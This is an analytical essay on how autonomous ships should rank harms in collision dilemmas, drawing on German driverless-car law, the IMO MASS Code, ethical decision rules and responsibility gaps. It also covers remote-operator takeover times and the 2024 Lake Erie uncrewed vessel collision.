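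The commission was more cautious about choices between one life and another. It held that these depend on the specific situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved. Futurism's *Germany Drafts World's First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars* quotes its conclusion that such decisions cannot be "clearly standardized". The commission thought programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but held that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice others who have no part in it.

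In 2021 the German parliament turned some of this into a technical requirement. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which appears with amendments up to May 2026 in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), applies to vehicles that drive themselves in an approved area without a driver. Such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce damage.
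2. If harm to one or another legally protected interest is unavoidable, it takes account of how important each interest is, and human life has the highest priority.
3. If danger to one or another human life is unavoidable, it gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

Under the third condition, a car that must hit one of two pedestrians may not choose between them by age, but the Act doesn't specify how it should choose. The Act also leaves open whether two lives count for more than one.

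In ordinary traffic, some decisions are also left to the car's software. The ordinance that implements the Act, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires the car to detect people, animals and objects around it and predict how they will move. The car must then weigh the risks to every affected interest, using the priorities in section 1e, and brake or swerve based on the result. Legislators fixed the top of the ranking but did not specify how much property damage justifies a given risk of injury.

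The rules for enforcing the ranking may be more useful to shipping than the ranking itself. The manufacturer must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority a binding declaration that the vehicle meets the conditions. The authority can demand access to the software and algorithms. It must also consent to any change to an approved vehicle, so an owner can't lawfully adjust the priorities in secret.

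The ranking can even override a human supervisor, who may order a manoeuvre from a distance. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop in as safe a place as possible. A tanker couldn't follow the same rule unchanged, because a stopped ship in a current may drift into the boat it was trying to avoid.

### Whether maritime law has an equivalent

The MASS Code has no equivalent of section 1e. In its chapter on design, the IMO asks for systems that minimise the threat to the autonomous ship, human life, the marine environment, other ships and infrastructure, without indicating that the order matters. In the chapter on risk assessment, it calls for attention to persons on board, the environment and the safety of the autonomous ship, but does not mention people on other vessels, although other chapters refer to human life in general.

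The Code's ban on avoiding a collision by creating an "intolerable risk" is also vague, because the Code defines such a risk only as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable. Under another provision, designers should prevent "unintended bias" in software. That might cover a program that unintentionally learned in training to keep further from tankers than from wooden boats, but apparently not one that does so because its owner wanted it to.

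The COLREGs don't rank harms either. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, comes somewhat closer, because its ban on discharging oil doesn't apply to a discharge necessary to save life at sea. The same exception covers a discharge necessary to secure the safety of a ship, so it also puts the ship's safety ahead of preventing pollution. But the exception only excuses a discharge, and doesn't require a master to risk a grounding for the sake of a fishing boat.

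A flag state could ask for the ranking in a ship's concept of operations, without waiting for a new treaty. Under the MASS Code, whoever seeks approval for a ship submits this document, which describes the ship and how it will operate. An owner who later changed the concept would have to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment.

### Strict priority at sea

The simplest ranking gives human life strict priority. It works well when the choice is between a fishing crew and a ship's hull. An empty cargo ship should scrape along a mudbank rather than endanger the crew, provided that doing so puts nobody at risk. The rule would also stop an owner from giving extra weight to repair bills.

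Strict priority can't by itself settle He's first case, in which the ship must hit one of two vessels. If the expected number of deaths is the same either way, it gives no answer. If the numbers differ, it favours the option with fewer expected deaths only if the designers have already decided to add lives together. They could instead compare the greatest risk to any one person, which might favour hitting a boat with twelve people aboard rather than one with two.

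Very small risks cause a different problem. In an invented example, a tanker can either hold its course, with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a fisherman, or leave the channel, with a 95 percent chance of a large oil spill. Under strict priority for human life, the tanker would leave the channel and almost certainly cause the spill. Yet people accept far greater risks to life for far smaller benefits whenever they let a loaded tanker sail.

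A spill can also endanger people, because crude oil gives off flammable vapour and crews have to go out in boats to clean it up. Suppose a large spill has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone. Leaving the channel then carries a risk of death of about 95 in a million, so under strict priority the tanker should now hold on instead. The result changes only because of the danger to the clean-up crews, as the ruined beaches made no difference in either case.

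Software that ranked risk to life strictly above everything else would almost never compare anything else, because two manoeuvres hardly ever carry exactly the same risk to life. Its choice would depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, and a ship's sensors and models can't estimate them that precisely.

The German Act may not require anything so extreme. It gives life the highest priority when one harm or another is unavoidable, which is different from letting a remote chance of death outweigh a near-certain loss. A regulator for ships would have to state that distinction explicitly.

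### A threshold and a weighted rule on the same case

A designer can avoid this result by setting a threshold, so that a difference in risk to life takes priority only if it exceeds that threshold. For example, if the threshold is one in 10,000 and two manoeuvres differ in risk to life by less than that, the ship compares the other damage they could cause.

Under a weighted rule, the ship minimises expected harm. If a large spill counts as a tenth of a death, a 95 percent chance of one counts as 0.095 deaths.

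The next table applies the two rules and strict priority to the same tanker, with different chances that holding course will kill one person in the boat. It leaves out any danger the spill poses to people.

| Chance of a death from holding on | Strict priority | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Leave | Hold on | Hold on |
| 1 in 1,000 | Leave | Leave | Hold on |
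| 1 in 5 | Leave | Leave | Leave |

The weighted rule lets the tanker accept a risk to the fisherman of up to 9.5 percent to prevent the spill. That would shock many people who agreed that a spill is a tenth as bad as a death. To make the tanker leave at a risk of 1 in 1,000, they would have to count a spill as about a thousandth as bad as a death. But then a thousand large spills would be no worse than one death, which some of them would reject too.

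The threshold fits these intuitions better, but a tiny difference in risk can reverse the decision. The tanker protects the coast if the risk to the fisherman is just under one in 10,000, and protects the fisherman if it is just over. Small risks also accumulate. If a fleet made 10,000 passages with a risk slightly below the threshold each time, it would kill about one person.

Comparing manoeuvres two at a time can also send the software in circles. Suppose the tanker has three options:

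| Manoeuvre | Chance of a death | Chance of a spill |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 95% |
| B | 0.8 in 10,000 | 50% |
| C | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0 |

A and B differ in risk to life by less than the threshold, so the rule ranks B above A because B is less likely to cause a spill. It ranks C above B for the same reason. But A and C differ by more than the threshold, so risk to life decides and A ranks above C. Whichever option the tanker takes, the rule ranks another one higher.

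The solution is to apply the threshold once. The software finds the manoeuvre with the lowest risk to life, discards every option whose risk is more than one in 10,000 higher, and picks the least damaging of the rest. That rules out C and selects B. This seems the most promising rule for a tanker and a small boat, because it protects the crew from any substantial extra risk without ignoring the oil. A regulator would still have to choose the threshold and say whether it applies to each person or to everyone in danger.

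### Keeping to traffic duties

The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes and colleagues have proposed an approach to driverless cars that reduces the need to rank lives. The car follows the duties it already has to other people under traffic law. If somebody else's mistake makes a crash unavoidable, the car tries to reduce the harm without shifting it onto people who had nothing to do with the mistake.

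In He's first case, one of the two vessels might have turned into the ship's path against the COLREGs while the other kept well clear. A duty-based ship would then slow down as much as it could, but it wouldn't swerve into the second vessel to save the first. Nobody would have to compare the two crews. Other mariners could also predict what the ship would do, which makes a collision less likely.

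The drawback is that the ship might hit a boat with twelve people aboard to avoid one with two. Defenders can reply that the two were entitled to rely on the traffic rules. That reply has some force, but less if the twelve are passengers who had no say in how their boat was steered.

Uninvolved parties are also harder to identify at sea than on a road. In most encounters, the COLREGs give duties to both vessels, including the stand-on vessel. In fog, two crews can do everything right and still end up too close to each other. A rule that depends on who made the mistake offers little guidance when neither crew made one, and when one did, the software may not be able to identify which.

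In the narrow channel, the approach could support the tanker masters' seemingly startling answer. If a fishing crew has failed to make room, running the tanker aground moves the harm from people involved in the encounter to uninvolved coastal residents. But a polluted beach is a different kind of harm from a drowning, so a duty-based rule for ships needs to specify whether it protects uninvolved people's livelihoods as well as their lives. If it protects both equally, the tanker masters were right to disagree with most of the junior mates.

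### Weighing competing claims

Ethical Valence Theory is a method of balancing the claims that different people have on a vehicle. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, designed it for driverless cars. It works in four steps:

1. The car checks every available action against three duties. It must not endanger the lives of its passengers, must not endanger other road users, and must obey the traffic rules.
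2. If every action would break at least one duty, the car treats the situation as a dilemma and switches from its normal planner to an ethical one.
3. Each person has a claim not to be harmed, which is stronger the worse the likely injury. Each person also has a valence, a rating that depends on criteria such as how vulnerable that kind of road user is.
4. A "moral profile" combines the claims and valences to select an action.

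One profile protects whoever has the highest valence unless that would put the passenger at severe risk. Another protects the passenger unless that would put someone with a higher valence at severe risk. In both, the threshold is based on how severe the risk to a person is, not on oil or property.

The theory fits the rule against discretion because, as Evans and colleagues stress, the car acts only on the moral principle its designers have selected. The theory also doesn't add people's claims together, so twelve people in a boat don't have a stronger claim than two unless one of the twelve would be hurt worse than either of the two. This protects individuals from losing out simply because they are outnumbered, but a regulator who wants fewer deaths would have to change this part of the theory.

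Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the valences. They could in principle reflect age, income or occupation. Evans and colleagues accept that the German commission's ban on personal features would leave little beyond broad types, such as cyclist and pedestrian. At sea the equivalent would be types of vessel, but these can act as proxies for personal features. Software that favoured yachts over wooden fishing boats would often favour the rich over the poor, even if it had no information about the people aboard.

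Setting priorities by even a relevant feature can have bad side effects. Evans and colleagues take an example from Goodall in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider would probably do less harm, but it would punish people for wearing helmets. Similarly, a ship programmed to hit the sturdier of two trawlers if it had to hit one would endanger that trawler's crew because the owner had bought a safer boat.

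The measure of harm would also need replacing. Evans and colleagues estimate injury partly from the difference in speed between the two parties. They put the threshold for severe injury at 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.78 for a frontal collision between vehicles. A ship moving at 12 knots covers about 6.2 metres per second, so its collision with a stationary boat would fall below both thresholds. But a collision that might only bruise someone in a car can cause people in a boat to drown. The relative sizes of the two vessels, the temperature of the water and the distance to the nearest rescuer probably matter more than the difference in speed.

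The theory is also an awkward fit for ships with nobody aboard, because its profiles balance passengers against people outside.

### Whether public preferences should set the ranking

If valences should reflect what society accepts, one could set them by asking people. The Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, asked visitors which of two crashes a driverless car should choose. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. They tended to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, although the strength of these preferences varied between regions.

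The size of the survey doesn't make it a good guide to what a ship should do. The visitors chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample even of people with internet access. They also chose between certain outcomes, whereas a ship faces uncertain ones. Above all, the preference for sparing the young conflicts with the German ban on weighing personal characteristics. If a majority's preference for younger people could override that ban, the ban wouldn't protect older people when they needed it.

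Evans and colleagues argue that people may refuse to use cars whose behaviour they find repellent, and then nobody gets the safety benefits. But they also argue that ordinary moral attitudes can reflect prejudice or ignorance, which a machine that copied those attitudes would repeat. They add that users' expectations do not closely match any existing moral theory.

A fisherman can't avoid autonomous ships the way a passenger can refuse to ride in an autonomous vehicle, which makes his opinion more important. A survey for ships should include fishing crews and coastal residents. It should also ask about probabilities, such as how small a risk to a boat's crew would have to be before respondents would accept it to prevent a large spill. The answers could help a regulator choose a threshold, but the regulator shouldn't use them to decide whether some people's lives count for less.

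### A choice made at a desk

One objection is that ranking harms in advance doesn't remove the choice. An engineer who sets a threshold still accepts that some fishermen may die, and does so for every ship that runs the software.

This is true, so the rule against discretion can't keep decisions about lives out of shipping. It changes who makes them and how. People deciding at a desk have time to consult others, compare options and look for mistakes such as the circular threshold. They don't yet know who will be in the boat, so it is harder to favour a particular person. People can also argue over a written threshold and change it after an accident.

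Those advantages exist only if other people can see the ranking and check whether the ship followed it. German law partly meets this condition for autonomous cars. The keeper must store data on accidents, near misses and unplanned evasive manoeuvres, and people with a legal claim after an accident can demand the data they need. In the MASS Code, the IMO similarly asks for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, storage for at least 30 days, and access for the flag state and accident investigators. It also says software should be auditable and traceable to the companies responsible for it.

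Auditors can compare the ship's behaviour with a ranking of priorities only if somebody wrote one down. The MASS Code doesn't require a written ranking, and it doesn't require owners to publish the software's priorities. A company could therefore satisfy the Code's provisions on records while fishing crews had no idea how its ships were programmed to treat them.

Publishing the ranking carries risks. If everyone knows that a tanker will run aground to avoid an occupied boat, some crews may take less trouble to get out of its way, and a pirate could use a small boat to force it onto a bank. But experienced fishermen already have expectations about what large ships will do, and a mistaken one can kill them. A regulator could publish the general order of priorities and the threshold while keeping secret the exact manoeuvres a ship would use against an attacker.

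## Keeping a person in charge: responsibility and time to act

A published ranking of harms shows who chose a ship's priorities, but not who should answer for a death when the software applies that ranking to an echo it has misread. Many people would solve this by having a human decide at the time. In their view, somebody must be able to answer for a death. Software can't, they argue, and people can fairly answer only for what they could control and foresee, so if the software decides, nobody can answer for the result.

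This would give He's principle a better foundation than the claim that AI exists to serve people. But it supports putting a person in charge only if that person really has control, which on a moving ship depends on having enough time to act.

### The responsibility gap

People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does, or its manufacturer if it is defective. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to hold either of them responsible when a machine goes on learning while people use it, because neither can predict or control its behaviour, and that this leaves a responsibility gap.

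Robert Sparrow turned this into an objection to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines a weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who are trying to surrender. It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they warned that the weapon might choose badly, or the commander if the weapon made the choice itself. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each killing, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

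A cargo ship fits this description only partly. Under the MASS Code, the owner should re-evaluate a ship's concept of operations whenever its software changes, so a ship that changed its own collision-avoidance software at sea would be hard to approve. The software would normally learn before the voyage, when people could still test the result.

Testing can't reveal everything the software will do, but people can be responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. A ferry company that sails with too few lifeboats is responsible for the danger, even though it doesn't know which passengers will drown. A manufacturer can't tell which fishing boat its software will fail to detect, but it can find out that the software fails to detect some. Somebody then decides that the error rate is low enough, and it is fair to ask that person to justify the decision.

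Even when people make the decisions, there isn't always somebody to blame, since two careful crews can still collide in fog. If every death required a culprit, people couldn't go to sea. It is more reasonable to require somebody to explain what happened, compensate the family and correct whatever went wrong. Danaher claims that a responsibility gap can be welcome in a tragic choice, but that claim is about blame, so this requirement still applies.

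### Who would answer for a fatal collision

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented collision between a crewless cargo ship and a crewed vessel. A remote operator is steering the cargo ship and sees that the two will collide unless the cargo ship changes course or speed. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the ship switches to autonomous operation. It is raining heavily and salt has built up on the camera lenses. The software can't classify the other vessel in time, so the ship doesn't turn. The other crew expect it to follow the COLREGs and realise too late that it won't, and several of them die.

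The analysis separates several senses of "responsible". Someone is causally responsible if what they did, or failed to do, was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the collision, even if it wasn't the only cause or the main one.

Legal responsibility depends on which law applies. To win a negligence claim, the families would have to show that someone owed the victims a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the deaths, and that the duty covered this kind of harm.

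Moral responsibility requires that a person was a cause of the deaths, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. It is then fair to ask the person for their reasons. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care people generally expect.

The next table shows how these tests apply to the main parties. The legal entries are based on Porter and colleagues' assumption that every party except the software had a legal duty to prevent its part of the accident.

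| Party | Part in the collision | Legal responsibility | Moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance software | Failed to classify the other vessel | None | None |
| Communications provider | Lost the connection | Possible, if it maintained the service badly | Left open |
| Remote operator | Sent no command, and may not have warned the other crew | Possible | None for the missing command; possible for failing to raise an alarm |
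| Shipowner | Let salt build up on the cameras | Possible, if maintenance was inadequate | Plausible, because the owner could have had the cameras cleaned and probably foresaw the danger |
| Ship manufacturer | Judged the system safe to install | Yes, because the case assumes a successful product liability claim | Plausible, if it could foresee how serious the software's limits were |

The software is one of the causes of the harm, but it isn't a legal person and can't choose to act differently. Porter and colleagues therefore reject any talk of transferring responsibility to it. Such talk could help companies avoid their own responsibility.

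In this case many people could be held responsible, and the difficulty is dividing responsibility among them. Convenience may distort that division. Lawyers might pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because a dirty lens is much easier to prove than a fault in a trained classifier. British law also makes it an offence for a ship to break the COLREGs, and prosecutors needn't prove intent, but the owner can escape conviction by showing that it took all reasonable precautions.

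The salt on the lenses makes responsibility easier to assign. If the owner had cleaned them and the manufacturer had tested the software thoroughly in rain, but an unusual combination of a wave and the other vessel's angle had still made the software fail, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The manufacturer would still have to explain why it accepted that error rate, and the flag state why it approved the ship. A strict liability law could also make the owner pay. The remaining gap in responsibility would be that nobody was at fault, which can also happen in an accident between two careful human crews.

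So accountability requires identifiable people to take responsibility for the software, its maintenance and its approval before the ship sails, but it doesn't require a human to choose the manoeuvre. There is still another good reason to involve a human during the voyage, because a person might notice a mistake before it kills anyone.

### What the MASS Code requires of the master

Under the IMO's MASS Code, the master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation even when the master is ashore and software is steering. The navigation system should not use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has approved it. The master should also receive alerts at all times, including one when the ship has to leave its planned route.

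People must be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control the ship's navigation. The override controls should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the navigation system, so that a fault that freezes its software doesn't disable them too. Only one location may control the ship at a time, so that a master in one centre and an operator in another don't steer it in opposite directions.

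But even with a switch that works immediately, an operator needs time to understand the situation. The IMO separately calls for operators to have "ample time" and enough information to establish situational awareness, which it defines as perceiving what is around the ship, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The Code doesn't specify how many seconds or minutes this requires. Under the Code, operators should also be able and prepared at all times to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", which nobody could do two seconds before a collision.

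An early override can be dangerous too. Suppose the northbound cargo ship has begun turning right to avoid the coaster. The master ashore opens the display, notices the shoal to the right but not the coaster, and cancels the turn. The ship then heads back towards the coaster's path, and the coaster's crew, who had seen it turn, may no longer know what the ship will do next.

A master who can override the software can also override the priorities that people settled beforehand. The Code has no equivalent of the German rule that a driverless car must refuse dangerous orders, and the IMO wants companies to maintain the master's overriding authority. If a tanker's software is about to run it aground to spare a small boat, the master can intervene and hold course. That would be right if the software has mistaken a buoy for a boat, but otherwise the master has replaced a ranking that other people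 debated with a hurried personal judgement. A ranking of harms should therefore bind the master as a standing instruction. The master should be free to correct the software's factual errors but not to reverse its priorities.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons to distinguish real authority over a machine from a token role. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, for example, is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

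Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define the idea more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and who knows that others may hold them responsible for those actions.

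Neither condition requires anyone to be steering. A tanker with nobody at the controls could meet both when it runs aground to spare an occupied boat, if it detected the boat correctly and the people who set and approved its priorities understood what they were doing. Even with a supervisor who can stop it, a tanker could fail both if the supervisor has no idea why it is turning and nobody else understands the software.

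The definition fits the practice of ranking harms beforehand, and it shows why an override alone isn't enough. It is less helpful for deciding how closely a supervisor needs to watch. If the software mistakes a boat for a buoy, it stops responding to the relevant facts, however well its designers understood it. A person could catch that mistake on the camera pictures, but only by looking at them in time.

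### Blame without control

In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish warns that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they were in charge only on paper. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the rest of the system, including the company that designed it.

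Porter and colleagues discuss the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone carried criminal liability. Prosecutors didn't charge the Uber company involved, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures. A "liability sink" is the legal counterpart of a moral crumple zone. It arises partly because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

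A master ashore could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the master is responsible for a ship that has been steering itself for three hours, and an alarm sounds 25 seconds before a collision. The master's name is on the documents, the override worked, and the recording shows that nobody pressed it. A court or a newspaper might blame the master on this evidence, even if no one could have understood the situation in 25 seconds.

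The conditions for moral responsibility offer some protection, because a master who couldn't practically have prevented the collision isn't to blame for failing to. Porter and colleagues also propose tests for whether a role is fair. The task should be clear, suited to its context and achievable with the support available, and should not conflict with the person's other duties. They consider it unrealistic to expect someone to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. Similarly, the IMO advises against giving remote operators any duty they can't carry out safely and effectively from the centre.

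Elish's warning doesn't excuse every supervisor. A supervisor who turns off an alarm to sleep has contributed to what follows. But the company may have contributed too, for example by scheduling a twelve-hour watch. An investigator should ask what the company expected the supervisor to do, and if anyone had tested whether a person could do it.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from an alert until a human understands the situation and has effective control. Reaching for the switch is usually a small part of it. An operator who has been watching another ship must first work out which ship needs help, where it is, what surrounds it and what the software is already doing.

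Veitch and colleagues (2024) tested takeovers by operators who supervised either one vessel or three and had either 20 or 60 seconds to act. The researchers chose these time limits as test conditions, so the 20-second limit is not evidence that 20 seconds is enough.

On inland vessels, Shyshova and colleagues (2024) found takeover times of more than 20 seconds. Wróbel and colleagues (2025) estimated that takeover takes minutes, but they used a survey, which records how long people think they would need rather than how long they actually take. Survey respondents may also include time to study the chart and call the other vessel, whereas participants in an experiment know that an alarm is coming. The two figures therefore shouldn't be averaged. A designer who wants a safe margin should plan for minutes until experiments in realistic conditions justify less.

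The next table converts these times into distances. The middle column shows how far one ship travels at 12 knots. The last two show how much closer two vessels get, first for the cargo ship and the coaster, which approach each other at 15 knots, and then for two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots each.

| Time | One ship at 12 knots | Cargo ship and coaster | Two ships head-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 120 metres | 150 metres | 250 metres |
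| 60 seconds | 370 metres | 460 metres | 740 metres |
| 5 minutes | 1 nautical mile | 1.25 nautical miles | 2 nautical miles |

If an alert comes when the coaster is 200 metres away and the operator takes 20 seconds to gain control, the vessels will be about 45 metres apart, with about 6 seconds left before they collide. The operator is then formally in control, but no order can prevent the collision.

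The alert must leave enough time for the person to take over and decide, and for the ship to respond. If these steps take two minutes, one minute and three minutes, the alert must come six minutes before the collision, when the coaster is 1.5 miles away, or 2.4 miles in the head-on case. That is easy to arrange when the other vessel is a large steel ship on a clear day, but a wooden boat with a weak radar echo may not appear on the display until it is much closer.

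A worse problem is that the software may not raise an alert at all. The IMO's examples of alerts, such as for an equipment failure or a system about to leave its operational design domain (the conditions in which it should work), depend on some system detecting that something is wrong. Software that mistakes a boat for a buoy with high confidence detects nothing wrong. The officer on the *Helge Ingstad* who mistook a moving tanker for a stationary object would have had no reason to call for help either, until it was nearly too late. Without an alert, nobody is told to take over, so takeover time is irrelevant and only a person who is already watching could notice the mistake.

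### One operator and several ships

Continuous watching is expensive and removes much of the economic appeal of autonomous ships. Companies will want each operator to supervise several ships, so the comparison between one vessel and three matters.

The more ships an operator oversees, the more likely it is that one will raise an alert while another already needs attention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each ship needs its operator's full attention for a total of 20 minutes in a four-hour watch, at random times. At any given moment, the chance that a particular ship needs attention is one in twelve. If an operator has three ships and one raises an alert, the chance that at least one of the other two already needs attention is about 16 percent. With ten ships, it is about 54 percent.

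Real alerts may cluster more than this. Three ships in the same fog could all lose track of small boats within a few minutes, and a faulty software update could affect ten ships at once. Under the MASS Code, an abnormal situation that affects more than one autonomous ship should count as an alarm, and an operator should be able to pass the alerts from selected ships to another workstation. That helps only if a colleague at the other workstation is free. Handing over a ship also adds a second takeover, because the colleague needs time to learn what is happening.

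Even an operator responsible for just one ship would find it hard to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens, and might lose the skill of steering through lack of practice. The IMO asks companies to design watchkeeping duties that keep people attentive, but it doesn't explain how. Companies could give operators regular decisions to make, such as confirming the software's identification of each nearby echo. This would also catch some of the software's high-confidence mistakes that never cause an alarm.

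### The Lake Erie collision

An accident on Lake Erie shows how little a nominal supervisor may be doing. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat ran into a small uncrewed research craft that was holding its position off Monroe, Michigan. The craft belonged to the U.S. National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was using it to collect water samples.

The craft, a SeaTrac SP-48, was 15.7 feet long. Its software brought it back towards preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. According to Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, the craft could not assess nearby traffic or act by itself to avoid a collision. Only the person ashore could have kept a lookout.

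That person was working from home. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* reports that the craft's navigational cameras were off. The recreational boat approached at about 20 knots, struck the craft and heeled sharply, throwing its driver to the deck. The driver had minor injuries. The craft, worth about $186,000, was a total loss, and the boat needed about $100,000 of repairs.

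The boat's driver had little chance of seeing the uncrewed craft and never saw what the boat had hit. The craft's fibreglass hull rose only about a foot above the water, in three-foot waves, and would probably have returned only a weak radar echo. The craft also had no horn or other sound signal. But Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* that the boat's radar mast was folded down and that the driver wasn't monitoring the radio or the electronic chart.

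In findings published on 27 October 2026, the NTSB concluded that the passive monitoring was inadequate for an area with regular recreational traffic and that the craft had no proper lookout. Someone was in charge of the craft throughout, but the way they supervised it could not have prevented the accident.

Even a more attentive supervisor would have had almost no option except to move the craft out of the boat's way. The supervisor couldn't have sounded a horn, and a radio call would have gone unheard. At 20 knots, the boat covered a nautical mile in three minutes, or about 200 metres in 20 seconds. If the cameras had been on and the supervisor had noticed the boat half a nautical mile away, the supervisor would have had 90 seconds to act, which is more than the 20 seconds in the inland study but less than the minutes in the survey.

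This makes it hard to put the accident down to one inattentive person. The supervisor was a cause and could presumably have switched on the cameras. But the manufacturer had built a craft that was hard to see, and NOAA used it on a route popular with recreational boats without adequately assessing the risk. The NTSB made three recommendations to NOAA, two to the Coast Guard and one to the manufacturer. None concerned the supervisor personally, but the NTSB doesn't assign blame, so this doesn't clear the supervisor. Still, the recommendations were addressed to the organisations that could change the arrangement, as Elish would want.

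Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the NTSB wants NOAA to match the level of monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy and to where and how it is operating. A craft that can detect traffic and steer clear of it may need only occasional attention in open water, but one that can do neither needs constant monitoring, however advanced its position-keeping software is.

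Regulators have been slow to turn this into rules. A NOAA incident notice (2024) records that the Coast Guard was asking for details of the craft's lighting and collision-avoidance system two days after the collision. According to the NTSB, as quoted by Swanson, the Coast Guard had drafted one policy on uncrewed vessels in 2020 and had been drafting another since 2021, but neither was public when the accident report came out. Better craft already exist. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Great Lakes District set to use autonomous sail drones* (2026) describes the vessels the service planned to use on the lakes this summer as highly visible and equipped with radar.

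The accident shows that an organisation can put a person in charge of a vessel and believe that this is enough, when the person has neither the information nor the equipment to prevent a collision. It is weak evidence about large autonomous ships, because the craft was tiny and had no collision-avoidance software for its supervisor to correct. It also doesn't show how often supervisors miss things, since uneventful watches don't lead to investigations.

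### Human pilots in coastal waters

He's proposal for human pilots to handle autonomous ships in coastal waters is a more demanding form of human control. A maritime pilot is a local expert who boards a ship to guide it through a harbour, channel or other difficult stretch. The questionnaire offers little support for the proposal, but other arguments for it are stronger.

A pilot who is already steering needs no time to take over. The pilot has watched the traffic develop, knows where the bottom is soft, and may recognise a fishing boat or its skipper. A pilot on the bridge can also speak to local crews in their own language and look out of the window when the radar is unclear. If the connection to shore fails, as it does in the case from Porter and colleagues, the pilot is still on board.

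The proposal also gives the hardest decisions to someone who understands the situation and can explain their choices afterwards. In most waters, though, the master keeps overall responsibility while the pilot gives the steering orders. With the master ashore, the two would need to agree clearly on who may overrule whom. Otherwise an argument over the radio could use up the time that the pilot's presence was meant to save.

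These benefits depend on the pilot steering. A pilot who sits on the bridge while the software steers has to notice a problem and take over, much as a remote operator would, though with a better view. A company might be tempted by this arrangement because the pilot could do paperwork or rest, and it would also create a convenient person to blame.

Ships with pilots can still face choices between harms. The *Bow Fortune* and the *Sola TS* both had pilots aboard when they collided with other vessels. In He's first case, a pilot would have to pick which vessel to hit. The proposal ensures that a human makes the choice, but gives no reason to expect that different pilots would choose the same way.

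It could also be expensive. Pilots usually board a ship by climbing a ladder up its side from a small boat, which is dangerous and sometimes fatal. A ship built to sail with nobody aboard would need a safe way to board, a working bridge and life-saving equipment. Under the MASS Code, the master should be aboard whenever anyone is. Read literally, this rule would also stop a pilot from boarding an empty ship unless a master boarded too. The IMO may not have intended this, and should clarify the rule before the Code becomes mandatory.

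The longer the coastal stretch, the closer the plan comes to keeping an ordinary crew. A voyage of 200 miles along a fishing coast takes almost 17 hours at 12 knots, too long for one pilot to steer safely. At least two would have to take turns, and they would need somewhere to sleep and eat. Putting a single pilot aboard could be a reasonable way to keep an expert in control during a short harbour approach, where the narrow channel in He's second case is likely to be. But the owner of a ship that always works near the coast might as well keep a crew.

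Guiding the ship from shore would reduce some of these drawbacks. The pilot could offer local knowledge without climbing a ladder and handle several short passages in a day. But the pilot would again depend on cameras and a connection, and lose much of the advantage over a remote operator. It would make more sense to use pilots ashore for simple approaches and put them aboard where a lost connection could kill someone.

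Outside pilotage waters, the open ocean is often easier for a remote operator to handle than fishing grounds. If two large ships approach each other head-on at 12 knots each and detect each other 12 miles apart, the operator has half an hour to understand the situation. In fishing grounds, the boats may be small, numerous and difficult to detect, and the nearest person who could steer the ship may be hundreds of miles away. If a ship at 12 knots first detects a drifting wooden boat one mile ahead, it will reach the boat in five minutes. If the operator needs three minutes to take over, the software will be steering for most of the approach, and the operator will have two minutes to choose a manoeuvre and wait for a heavy ship to respond.

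## What a ship with nobody aboard owes to people at sea

When a crewless ship comes upon a drifting boat, software may do all the steering until an operator takes over. During those minutes, the software can often let the ship be damaged to spare other people, without endangering a crew. A car that swerves off a bridge to avoid a pedestrian may kill its passengers, and a master who runs a ship aground puts the crew at risk. If a ship with nobody aboard hits a sandbank, or wrecks its engine by going suddenly into reverse, the loss falls mainly on the owner, the insurers and whoever is waiting for the cargo. Even a regulator who rejected strict priority for human life could require crewless ships to risk this kind of damage to spare people.

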